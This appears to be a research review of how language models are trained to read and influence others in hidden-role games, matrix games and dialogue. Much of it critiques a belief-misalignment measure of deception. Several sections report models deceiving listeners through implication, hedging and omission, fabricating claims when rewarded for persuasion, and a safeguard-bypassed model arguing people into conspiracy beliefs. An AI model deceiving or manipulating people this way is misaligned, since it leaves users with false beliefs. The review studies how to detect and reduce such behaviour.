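Identifying an evil player requires only a first-order belief, and so does identifying Merlin. But Merlin, unlike other good players, knows who is evil, so a clever Assassin might think about what each player knows and look for one who acts on information that an ordinary player would lack. The Assassin might instead learn that Merlin tends to reject certain teams, without considering what Merlin knows.

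To choose whom the group will vote against, a model must predict actions. According to the abstract, training improved predictions of other agents' future decisions, and the reading objective allows a model to state such predictions. However, the results report accuracy only for roles and teams. The influence tasks depend on such predictions indirectly, since a speaker has to produce a message that will change votes but doesn't have to state a forecast.

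None of the rewards checks a second-order belief. No agent has to say whom another player suspects or what that player thinks of the agent. The influence reward measures only other players' decisions, which may differ from their beliefs, as may the votes in the Among Us polls.

Second-order beliefs could still help. In a game with a Seer, who can secretly look at another player's card, a Minion should adapt its message to whether the Seer has seen the Werewolf's card. If the Seer has seen it, accusing someone else will not persuade the Seer, and the Minion may do better to make the other players distrust the Seer. A test could keep the public discussion the same and change only which card the Seer saw, as long as the Minion could find this out privately. The preprint includes no such test.

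### Reading and influence together

A model that can influence other players but misreads them may persuade its own side to vote out an innocent player. The researchers first tested this without training, by adding instructions to the prompts of the good players in Werewolf. The reading instructions asked them to keep explicit beliefs about the hidden roles, and the influence instructions asked them to plan what effect a message should have. Qwen3-4B won 21% of its games with neither set, 30% with the reading instructions, 12% with the influence instructions and 34% with both. All five models did best with both sets, gaining 3 to 13 points over no added instructions. Only Qwen3-4B did worse with the influence instructions alone than with none.

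*The Stackelberg Speaker* suggests that rewarding only influence can be enough if another model reads the players. Zhang, Ye and colleagues rewarded their rewriter only for influence, but the commercial model that drafted its messages had already analysed the game. When all the villagers used the rewriter, they won 52% of 50 games of Werewolf, compared with 18% without it.

Zhang and colleagues then trained for both skills in full games. One model controlled every player on a side, with each player seeing only its own private information, and the other side did not learn. The reward was:

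R = λ_read R_read + λ_inf R_inf + λ_aux R_aux − λ_fmt P_fmt − λ_leak P_leak

R_aux rewards useful events during the game, such as voting out an opponent or protecting a teammate. P_fmt penalizes invalid output, and P_leak penalizes illegally revealing hidden information in public. The λs are weights, whose values the preprint does not give. Winning is not part of the reward, and the researchers recorded wins only to see whether the trained skills helped.

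The separate rewards seem to have helped a great deal. The win rate rose from about 0.25 to nearly 1 in six-player Werewolf, from about 0.10 to at least 0.95 in the nine-player game, and from near zero to between 0.65 and 0.75 in Avalon. The reading and influence scores also rose. In six-player Werewolf, for example, reading went from about 0.05 to 0.70 and influence from about 0.10 to more than 0.60.

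These figures make the comparison with outcome reward look simpler than it is. The earlier experiments trained one player in changing roles, while these trained a whole side. The preprint says that rewarding wins gave a sparse and unstable signal in preliminary runs of the full-game method, but gives no results from those runs. It also does not report full-game training with the reading reward or the influence reward alone, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

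Winning was also close to what the reward measured. The good side wins Werewolf by voting out the werewolves, and both R_inf and R_aux can reward it for doing that, so they give earlier and more frequent feedback on almost the same achievement. The method still does not judge messages individually, because it adds all the reward components into one score per game and GRPO applies that score to all of a player's output. The speaking reward in Among Us, by contrast, applied to each message separately.

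Some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the right format. Naming one suspect at random in a six-player game with one werewolf would give an average reading score of 0.2, four times the score at the start of training, so the untrained model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training that corrected this would raise its reading score and probably its win rate.

A high influence score may also reflect coordination more than persuasion. When one good player proposes a vote, most of the others who ought to follow are copies of the same model. They could learn a convention, such as always supporting the first accusation, like the crewmates' convention of silence in Among Us. This helps only if the first accuser is usually right, and it involves no judgement about what would convince a particular listener.

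The nine-player Werewolf model played 100 games against each of nine other language models, which played the werewolves. Its win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B, so it had not just learned the weaknesses of one opponent. However, the trained model still controlled the whole good side, so these games do not show whether it could persuade teammates that had not learned alongside it. The size of the improvement is also uncertain because there are no results for the untrained model against the same opponents.

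### How evaluators rated the games

The researchers also collected ratings of complete nine-player games from before and after training. The evaluators did not know which model had played. They saw the roles, the discussion, the votes and the good players' private reasoning, and gave scores from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
| Social reading | 1.35 | 2.25 |
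| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| Strategic correctness | 1.21 | 2.38 |

Among 74 matched pairs of games, the trained model scored higher for overall value in 42, tied in 25 and scored lower in 7. The improvement in human-like play was not statistically significant (p = 0.067), and trained players could still repeat accusations or change their suspicions abruptly. Even after training, every average score was below the middle of the scale. The evaluators were told not to reward winning for its own sake, but they could see who had won, which may have affected their scores.

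The preprint is also unclear about how many of the evaluators were people. It says invited human participants supplied all 178 ratings, 89 for each model. But it also describes the 74 pairs as part of a "scalable evaluation", and repeats the analysis without games in which Qwen3.7-Plus played the werewolves, because of an overlap with the evaluator. This suggests that a language model rated the 74 pairs. If it gave each game one rating, people supplied at most 15 of the 89 ratings for each model. Until the researchers clarify this, the scores are weak evidence that people find the trained model more persuasive or useful.

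### Shaping an opponent without a belief reward

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* shows that language models can learn to influence others from a game's payoffs alone. Its method, ShapeLLM, is a form of opponent shaping, like LOLA, but it doesn't need the opponent's parameters or learning rule. Unlike D-BOS, it also doesn't estimate the opponent's beliefs. The researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on repeated games in which each player chooses between two actions by writing a single token.

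Training consists of trials of five episodes, each with 20 rounds. The opponent is an ordinary learner that sees the rules and the previous round's moves. After every episode, it updates its parameters to earn more per episode. The shaper also sees how often each combination of moves has occurred since the trial began. It updates only at the end of the trial, to increase its total payoff over all five episodes. It therefore has a reason to give up points early if that leads the opponent to learn behavior that earns the shaper more later.

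The table shows average payoffs per round after training in four games. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma used here, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. In matching pennies, the shaper wins a point from the opponent if their choices match and loses one if they differ. In chicken, the best result for a player is to drive straight while the other swerves, and the worst is for both to drive straight. In this Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 if they catch the stag together.

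| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

To average 3.96 in the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper must have defected against a cooperating opponent in at least about 96% of rounds. The opponent would have earned 1 a round by defecting too, but it had learned to keep cooperating. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a time while the opponent kept cooperating, and finally reduced it further. In matching pennies, the shaper could win almost every round only because the opponent had become predictable, since an opponent that chose at random would have broken even.

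The same method also produced cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, two ordinary learners usually settled on hunting hare, but when an ordinary learner was paired with a shaper, both learned to hunt the stag. Unlike Nguyen and colleagues' guilt-averse agents, the shaper did this without explicitly estimating what its partner expected.

The researchers checked whether the shaper succeeded just because it saw more. They gave one ordinary learner a count of past moves that restarted with each episode. This learner and its ordinary opponent still ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and roughly breaking even in matching pennies. In chicken, the learner with the count did well with one set of action labels and badly with another. So the extra information was not enough without training across the opponent's updates. In chicken, though, the shaper may also have benefited from changing more slowly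 than its opponent, since it updated less often and had a lower learning rate in most runs. If one player keeps driving straight, a faster learner can adapt by swerving, and this check did not separate that effect from deliberate shaping.

These results mean that an agent can learn to influence another learner without a belief reward. However, the games gave it much better feedback than Werewolf does. The shaper received a payoff after each of the 100 rounds in a trial and had only two useful actions, whereas a Werewolf player may write many messages before a single win or loss. Together with the Assassin's progress on wins alone, this suggests that rewards for reading and influence help mainly when the result of a game gives too little guidance about what to do.

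ShapeLLM also avoids much of the problem that belief rewards address, because its games have no hidden roles or other secrets. The shaper can succeed by learning how the opponent's moves change in response to its own. However, the shaper needs an opponent that keeps updating its parameters between episodes. The other players in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had fixed parameters, so a speaker could influence them only through what they read during the game.

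## Dialogue training that penalises leaving the listener with false beliefs

Influence rewards in hidden-role games reinforce messages that sway other players, whether or not the messages are true, and even the crewmates in Among Us sometimes invented evidence. Abdulhai and colleagues instead trained a language model to keep belief misalignment low. This measure, which they published in October 2025, increases when a conversation leaves the listener with less accurate beliefs.

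### Four kinds of conversation

In each task, the speaker knows something that the listener does not. A seller wants a buyer to view a house, and knows whether it is big, whether the neighbourhood is quiet, and whether it has a garage, a basement and a backyard. A nutritionist wants a patient to take up habits that raise energy levels, and knows which of five habits work. A charity worker asks someone with a 2-dollar bonus to donate some of it, and knows facts that could discourage a donation, including that only 65% of donations reach children, compared with over 80% at rival charities. In Deal or No Deal, two negotiators divide books, hats and balls without knowing what each item is worth to the other.

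Language models play both parts, and the speaker has up to ten turns. The listener's instructions give it no reason to suspect deception. A separate language model estimates the listener's belief about each fact. The researchers generated about 24,500 conversations this way.

### How the measure works

Let φ be the list of facts, with 1 for each true one and 0 for each false one. Let b₀ be the listener's beliefs before the speaker's first utterance and b_n its beliefs after the last of n utterances:

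R_misalignment = (‖φ − b_n‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁) / n

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose there are two facts, φ is (1, 0), and the listener's beliefs move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.6) over four utterances. The distance from the truth grows from 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 to 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the misalignment is (1.4 − 1.0)/4 = 0.1. A negative value means the listener ended up closer to the truth.

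Averaging the change after each utterance gives the same result, because the intermediate distances cancel. The measure therefore closely resembles the speaking reward in Among Us, except that it covers several facts instead of one.

Because the measure divides by n, the misalignment would have halved to 0.05 if the speaker in the example had added four utterances of small talk, even though the listener would have been just as wrong. The measure also subtracts the starting distance, so a buyer who wrongly believes throughout that the house has a backyard adds nothing to the score, although some philosophers count letting a person continue in a false belief as deception. When the measure is used as a penalty, the seller still has a reason to correct the buyer, because a correction makes the score negative.

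### Cases that the other measures miss

Abdulhai and colleagues compared belief misalignment with four other measures. They also asked 20 people to rate 60 conversations for deceptiveness on a scale of 1 to 5, and calculated how closely each measure followed the ratings.

| Measure | What it scores | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of utterances that a judge model considers deceptive | 0.672 |
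| Deception rating | The judge's average rating of the utterances, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
| Falsehood count | Share of utterances that the judge considers false | 0.609 |
| Deceptive regret | Average size of the change in the listener's beliefs, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | Change in the listener's distance from the truth, per utterance | 0.788 |

The first three measures score individual utterances, so a speaker can mislead the listener without raising their scores. In one sample conversation, a customer wants a laptop with a touchscreen. The laptop has none, but the sales agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel" and, when the customer asks whether that means a touchscreen, talks about a smooth workflow. The customer ends up believing the laptop has a touchscreen, yet the deception count is 0. *From Hallucination to Scheming*, a 2026 taxonomy, calls this pragmatic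 distortion, as distinct from fabrication and omission.

Hedging can mislead a listener without raising the deception rating or the falsehood count. In another sample, giving up carbohydrates does raise energy levels, but the nutritionist qualifies the point so heavily that the patient could easily conclude that it doesn't. The rating stays at about 1, the lowest possible, and the falsehood count stays at 0.

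Deceptive regret has the opposite problem because it counts every change in belief, even a correction. When an honest seller corrects a buyer's only two false beliefs, regret is 2, which is high, while belief misalignment is −0.67.

The human ratings favour belief misalignment, but not decisively. With 60 conversations, a 95% confidence interval for its correlation with the ratings runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, which includes the correlation for regret. Belief misalignment also gives every fact the same weight, even facts the buyer doesn't care about, such as whether the house has a garage. An earlier paper, *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024), counted the reward that a listener loses by acting on what it heard. In its house-selling scenario, lost reward alone had a correlation of 0.34 with the ratings of 50 people, less accurate beliefs had 0.67,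 and a combination had 0.70. In a nutrition scenario the figures were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.37, so consequences seem to matter to people as well.

### Scores for eight models

Abdulhai and colleagues then measured eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, without telling them to deceive. The two models marked "base" had no training to follow instructions.

| Model | House | Nutrition | Charity | Deal or No Deal | Average |
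|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base) | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
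| Mistral Instruct | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.38 |

These scores are raw values that the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, not rates of deception. In the house task, the raw scores ran from about −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear, a conversation that left the buyer as well informed as before would score 0.67. In that case, on average, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct left buyers about as well informed as before, and the other seven models left them better informed.

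The headline figures are hard to reconcile with the table. Abdulhai and colleagues report that models deceive in about 26% of turns, which matches the average deception count over the four tasks (0.263), not belief misalignment. They also report a rate of 43% for models with safety training based on human feedback, but in the table the six instruction-tuned models average 0.41 and the two base models average 0.43. Their project page describes the 43% as a distance "away from the truth", which fits the measure better than a rate does. The study's listing at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, repeats the original wording under the new title *Deception in Dialogue*.

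A good measure of deception should rise when a model follows an instruction to lie. This one rose in only 19 of the 32 combinations of model and task. In the house task, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 0.47 when told to lie, 0.68 with no such instruction and 0.75 when told to be honest. The researchers suggest that safety training overrides the instruction to lie, and that an instruction to be honest can backfire. The measure may also track lying poorly. The researchers do not report how many falsehoods the models told under each instruction, which would help to decide between these explanations.

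In *LH-DECEPTION*, Xu et al. had an independent auditor model review long interactions by 11 newer frontier models, and found that deception varied by model and increased under pressure. They did not estimate anyone's beliefs, so their results are not comparable with these scores.

### Training with the penalty

The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the house task, using 9,700 training examples. They trained some versions only to imitate existing conversations. They trained others further with reinforcement learning or KTO, a method that learns from examples marked as desirable or undesirable.

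| Version | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, for low misalignment | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, for both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE, for low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

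The reported 77.6% reduction is the fall from 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned model to 0.11 with PPO. The percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary, but the fall is large compared with the differences between untrained models. If the scale is linear, saying nothing useful scores 0.67, so the trained seller must have been informing buyers rather than staying silent. On that scale, a score of 0.11 would mean removing about 0.84 of a false belief per utterance. If buyers start with half of the five facts wrong, that is possible only in conversations of about three utterances, so the seller may have learned to state the facts and stop.

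The task reward fell by a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, though Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant sacrifice in task performance. With a test set of 2,400 examples, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Training for honesty may not be the cause either, because KTO aimed at the task reward alone also ended at 0.40. Imitating filtered conversations cut misalignment to 0.25 with almost no loss of task reward, the best trade-off in the table. The researchers report no PPO version trained for both goals, so the trade-off under their strongest method is unknown.

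They also tested the trained models only on the house task. The appendix describes the facts about the house as fixed, although one sample conversation uses different ones. If most training conversations shared the same facts, the seller could have learned to recite them without becoming more honest in general.

### What the simulated listener believes

Since the reward comes from one language model's guesses about another's beliefs, training may teach the speaker to improve those guesses without making the listener's beliefs more accurate. The sample conversations give some reason to worry. The nutritionist's patient begins by saying that she wants more protein but has no interest in giving up carbohydrates, drinking herbal tea or exercising. After a first reply that discusses only protein, the estimator guesses that she thinks only protein works. This matches what she said she wants, so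 the estimator seems to have confused her preferences with her beliefs. Her estimated belief about carbohydrates is already wrong when the nutritionist hedges about them three replies later, so the hedge cannot explain the score of 0.33 that the researchers attribute to it.

They use a charity conversation to show that the measure detects omission. The worker never admits that the charity has not yet helped 100 children, and the misalignment is 0.25. But the donor already believed before the conversation that the charity had helped 100 children, so this error adds nothing to the score. The whole increase comes from the final estimate of the donor's beliefs, in which the donor wrongly thinks that running costs are high and no longer believes in a planned kitchen that the worker has described throughout. Both errors would make a donor less generous, so a deceptive fundraiser would be unlikely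 to aim for them.

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can overstate deception if a listener reads too much into minor cues, and understate it if the listener is sceptical. They reply that these problems do not arise because their listener is rational, but the samples make that hard to accept. They also cite earlier findings that language-model judges often agree with people, and their own human ratings support the measure on average. However, they report no human ratings of the trained models' conversations, and those ratings would show whether a speaker had learned to exploit the estimator.

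Liu and colleagues question the simulated listener directly, so they don't need a separate guesser, but it is still unclear whether people would respond the same way. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares simulated listeners with data from human conversations. Its human persuaders earned $1 for every 20 percentage points they moved their partner in the assigned direction, up to $5. Such a comparison could show which simulated listeners are realistic enough to use in training.

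### Known facts and unknown intentions

The measure needs a list of facts whose truth the program knows. Such a list is easy to write for an invented house, but not for a conversation about politics or which job to take. The design also leaves out inferences from one fact to another. For example, a seller could truthfully mention that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer might wrongly infer that it has many bedrooms. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this case but excluded such links because human raters would have found them hard to judge.

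When the truth isn't available, researchers can look for inconsistency in the model itself. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* gives a model one score for its bias towards a hidden objective and another for the mismatch between its internal belief and what it states. In tests of 16 models, the two scores rose together, and for most models they rose as the tasks got harder.

The speaker may also have been clumsy, or the listener careless, so a harmful effect on beliefs does not prove intent. *Tall Tales at Different Scales* treats lying as a gap between what a model states and what it believes, and calls it deception only if there is also intent. Abdulhai and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether deception requires intent, and recommend measures based on the speaker's language to anyone concerned with it. They also conclude that deception can emerge as goal-directed behaviour,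 but the listener's beliefs alone cannot establish this.

Two evaluation methods from 2026 do not assess intent. *ASSERT* (2026) checks for misrepresentations, including omissions, that would plausibly affect a user's understanding or decisions. *AgentDecept* (2026) checks for misleading statements about an agent's task or actions, but makes an exception for an agent that relied on a corrupted tool result it had no reason to doubt. Belief misalignment has no such exception, so it would penalise an honest mistake as heavily as a lie with the same effect.

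### The same quantity with the opposite sign

Multiplying belief misalignment by −1 turns the penalty for false beliefs into a reward for them, and the facts, the listener and the estimates of its beliefs can all stay the same. The imposters in Among Us trained on a reversed reward like this. Under the BBM reward of Aitchison and colleagues, an agent likewise gains by misleading observers about its role. *GoodLiars*, a student project by Beharry, Gallagher and John, rewarded a lying model after each turn for changing its target's beliefs, though the damage was more uneven than earlier single-turn results had suggested.

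A reward that ignores the truth can also encourage lying. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for shifting a simulated listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, the shift Qwen3-4B achieved rose from 0.49 to 0.86. On a test set named after the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The models also fabricated substantially more in house-showing and nutrition tasks they had not been trained on.

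In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version with its safeguards bypassed was as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it. Arguing for the truth therefore gave the model no advantage that could offset a reward that mistakenly encouraged false beliefs.

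## Hide-and-seek against opponents whose beliefs are known

Abdulhai and colleagues had to rely on one language model's guesses about what another believed. Xie and colleagues avoid this by having language models play against short programs that store their beliefs as numbers. The researchers can read those numbers before every move, so they can check whether a model that plays well also correctly identifies what its opponent expects.

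In each round of this simple hide-and-seek game, the hider and the seeker each choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker gains 1 point if they choose the same place and loses 1 if they don't, and the hider gets the opposite. In the main experiments, a match lasts 50 rounds, and each model plays 20 matches in each role against each opponent. The model sees the rules and all earlier rounds but isn't told what kind of opponent it has.

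A player who tosses a coin in every round averages zero, whatever the opponent does. The average over 20 matches has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a score of 2 or 3 is hard to distinguish from coin-tossing. A score well below zero means the opponent has found a pattern in the player's choices.

### How the opponents form beliefs

Some of the opponents follow simple rules. One chooses at random with a fixed bias, and another learns which choice has led to more reward. A win-stay, lose-shift opponent repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss.

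The more sophisticated opponents are called k-ToM players, where k is the depth of their reasoning about the other player. *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) used them to study how people learn in competitive games. The simplest, ToM0, assumes that the other player tends to choose one place and that this tendency may drift over time, but it does not model the reasons for the tendency.

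Suppose a ToM0 player is hiding and the two places are a tree and a wall. Let b be its belief that the seeker will look behind the tree. It stores this belief as a number x, the log-odds, and updates it after each round:

b = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

new x = x + w · (a − b)

Here a is 1 if the seeker looked behind the tree and 0 if it looked behind the wall, so a − b is the error in the hider's prediction. The step size w depends on how uncertain the hider is and how quickly it thinks the seeker's tendency can change. In the full model w varies from round to round, but the example below keeps it at 1.

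The hider then compares its expected payoffs. Hiding behind the tree is worth 1 − 2b to it, and hiding behind the wall is worth 2b − 1. It usually picks the better place, but with some randomness:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/β))

D is the value of the tree minus the value of the wall, q is the probability that the hider chooses the tree, and β sets the amount of randomness. With β at 0.5, the opening rounds might go like this:

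| Round | Hider's belief that the seeker will choose the tree (b) | Probability that the hider chooses the tree (q) | Seeker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tree |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.27 | tree |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.16 | wall |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.42 | – |

In round 1, the hider has no expectation about where the seeker will look. The seeker looks behind the tree, so x rises from 0 to 0.5 and b to 0.62. The hider now prefers the wall and chooses the tree with probability q = 0.27. After the seeker looks behind the tree again in round 2, b reaches 0.71 and q falls to 0.16. A seeker who understood this would look behind the wall in round 3 and find the hider 84% of the time.

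A ToM1 hider assumes that the seeker is a ToM0 player, so it has to work out where the seeker expects it to hide. Suppose the hider chose the wall in the first two rounds. By the same arithmetic, a ToM0 seeker would now expect the hider to choose the wall with probability 0.71, and would look there with probability 0.84. The ToM1 hider therefore estimates a 0.16 chance that the seeker will search the tree, and hides there with probability 0.94.

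In both cases, the seeker has looked behind the tree twice and the hider has used the wall twice. A ToM0 hider will probably stay at the wall, while a ToM1 hider will probably move to the tree. The example assumes that the ToM1 hider knows the seeker's step size and randomness. In the real model, the hider has to estimate them from the seeker's choices, and here it would learn something from the seeker not following it to the wall in round 2.

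A ToM2 player assigns probabilities to its opponent being ToM0 or ToM1 and updates them by Bayes' rule. This takes more memory. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the state of a ToM0 opponent consists of 2 numbers, that of a ToM1 opponent 13, and that of a ToM2 opponent 37.

### Why winnings are not enough

Devaine and colleagues' experiment on people shows why these opponents are useful. Participants played the same game with the same feedback under two descriptions, as hide-and-seek against other players and as a choice between slot machines. They beat the more sophisticated opponents when they thought they were playing hide-and-seek, but lost to them when they thought they were gambling. Thinking of the opponent as having a mind seems to have helped them learn.

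Winnings alone are often harder to interpret. In *Reading wild minds* (Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues, 2017), 39 animals from seven primate species played a version in which a keeper followed a program's instructions to hide fruit in one hand. The animals tended to lose to both ToM0 and ToM1. A learner that never considers the keeper's beliefs would get this result, but so would one that considers them and wrongly assumes the keeper is trying to help. The researchers had to analyse the order of the animals' choices to distinguish these explanations.

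A player can also win without representing beliefs. Forgeot d'Arc, Devaine and Daunizeau (2020), in *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism*, describe a rule called influence learning. It tracks the opponent's tendency, as ToM0 does, and corrects for how the player's own last move is likely to affect the opponent. In simulations the rule beats ToM0 but loses to ToM1 and deeper players. It also best explained how most of the 24 autistic adults in the study played. They beat ToM0, while the 24 non-autistic adults broke even against it.

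For these reasons, Xie and colleagues score three things separately:

- The payoff shows whether the model's choices worked against this opponent.
- A forecast is the model's estimate of q, the probability of the opponent's next move.
- A belief report is the model's estimate of b, what the opponent expects the model to do. Since b is itself a belief, an accurate report requires a second-order belief.

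A seeker can get a good payoff without an accurate forecast. In round 3 of the example, the hider has a 0.16 chance of choosing the tree. A seeker who thinks the chance is 0.45 will still make the best choice and look behind the wall, as will a seeker who knows the true figure.

### Bigger models, more reasoning and more training

Larger models and more reasoning did not consistently improve play. Against ToM2, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, averaged −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version averaged −13.0 and −16.1. Against the same opponent, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, averaged −1.6, −3.0 and −2.3 as hider at low, medium and high effort. Against ToM1, its best result came at high effort, −0.6 compared with −6.0 at low effort, so the effect of reasoning effort depends on the opponent.

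The models did far better against win-stay, lose-shift. In one set of 20 matches, the largest Qwen2.5 model scored exactly 48 every time, which means it won 49 rounds and lost one. This result is less impressive than it looks, because a seeker or hider can win every round after the first by alternating between the two places, without paying any attention to its opponent. For example, a hider using win-stay, lose-shift moves if the seeker finds it and stays if the seeker misses, so its next hiding place is always the one the seeker did not just choose.

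Xie and colleagues also asked some models to write down the opponent's likely strategy, its next move and the best reply before choosing. Against ToM2, this raised GPT-5.4's average score as hider by 9.0 points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1) but had no clear effect on its average as seeker. The same instruction lowered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score against win-stay, lose-shift by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider.

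The written steps did not always agree with each other. In a separate set of games, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B playing as seeker always chose the action it had named as best, but that action followed from its prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions. In the rest, it predicted that the hider would be in one place and named the other as the best place to look. As hider, it drew the right conclusion 959 times. The seeker's errors resemble the rock-paper-scissors result of Riemer and colleagues, in which a model predicted its opponent's move but did not use the prediction.

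The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used recorded games in which each decision was labelled with the best reply to the opponent's actual move. Reinforcement learning with GRPO gave the largest reward for predicting the opponent's actual move, and smaller rewards for naming the best reply and choosing it. The table shows average payoffs per match for some of the resulting models.

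| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | ToM2 | −13.5 | −14.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | ToM2 | +2.3 | −1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | GPT-5.4 | +1.9 | −14.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | Win-stay, lose-shift | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | ToM2 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the model's results against ToM2, but only to about the level of random choice. The model may have become less predictable without getting better at predicting its opponent. The labels could encourage this because ToM2's moves are partly random, and a model that cannot predict them does best in training by giving both choices similar probabilities. However, the fine-tuned model's choices cannot have been fully random, since GPT-5.4 still beat it heavily when it was the hider.

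The reinforcement-learned model did best against the opponent that alternation defeats. Its scores against ToM2 were again close to zero. The model had already been through supervised fine-tuning when reinforcement learning began. The researchers did not save a matching test from before reinforcement learning, so the table does not show how much of the +38.3 came from that training.

### Forecasts with and without knowledge of the opponent

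Xie and colleagues tested the models' forecasts on recorded games, so that a forecast could not change what happened next. They scored the forecasts by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between each forecast and the true value. Squaring makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones that add up to the same size.

A model's error can't be interpreted without knowing how hard the values were to guess. If an opponent's beliefs stay close to 0.5, even a model that has learned nothing can get a small error by guessing near 0.5. The researchers therefore compare each model with a constant guess of 0.5 on the same decisions. This guess ignores the history, so a model that extracts accurate information from the history should beat it.

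Qwen2.5-7B learned to forecast well when it was fine-tuned on the true values of q and given the opponent's type and settings. It was not given the opponent's current beliefs or the exact rules for updating them. On 60 new matches, its error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for the constant guess.

The skill depended heavily on knowing the opponent's type and settings. On another set of matches, the error was 0.012 with this information and 0.052 without it. In the tree-and-wall example, the same two rounds imply opposite forecasts for ToM0 and ToM1, so a player who must work out the opponent's type may need many rounds before one type looks more likely.

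More varied training reduced the problem. The researchers continued the fine-tuning in two versions, one that always included the information about the opponent and one that left it out of half the examples. When the models then had to forecast from history alone, the first version's error was 0.049 and the second's was 0.034, about 32% lower. The forecasts improved for ToM1 and ToM2 but got worse for ToM0. For ToM2, the improvement over the constant guess could be due to chance.

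Two smaller experiments used reinforcement learning to reward accurate forecasts, an approach similar to Oguntola and colleagues' prediction reward. In one, the reward grew as the model's forecast approached the true q, with small bonuses for consistent answers, meaning those in which the chosen action followed from the forecast. After 120 updates, over 99% of the answers were consistent, but the forecast error in new games was 0.117, worse than the constant guess's 0.078.

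The other experiment added a small reward for accurate belief reports. After 25 updates, the model's average payoff as seeker had risen from −13.7 to −4.3, even though its accuracy in predicting the opponent's moves had fallen from 70% to 60%. Its belief error was 0.106, about four times that of the constant guess. The trial was brief, with six matches in each role, and the researchers could not fully verify its records, so it provides little evidence about whether such a reward could work.

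### Inferring a belief and using one

To exploit an opponent's belief, a player has to infer it from what has happened and then use it to choose a move. The tests of GPT-5.4 separate these two abilities, which a player normally uses together.

In a test on 24 matches, GPT-5.4 saw only the history. In one condition it forecast the opponent's next move, and in the other it also reported the opponent's belief. Its belief reports were less accurate than a constant guess of 0.5, with a mean squared error of 0.027 compared with 0.013. The reports were typically about 0.16 away from the opponent's actual belief, and the constant guess was typically about 0.11 away.

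The reports may have contained some information even though their error was worse than the constant guess's. Suppose the true beliefs in two rounds are 0.6 and 0.4, and a model reports 0.9 and 0.1. The model is right both times about which move the opponent expects, but its error is 0.09, compared with 0.01 for the constant guess. GPT-5.4 may have been overconfident in this way. Even so, its figures were not reliable measurements of what the opponent believed.

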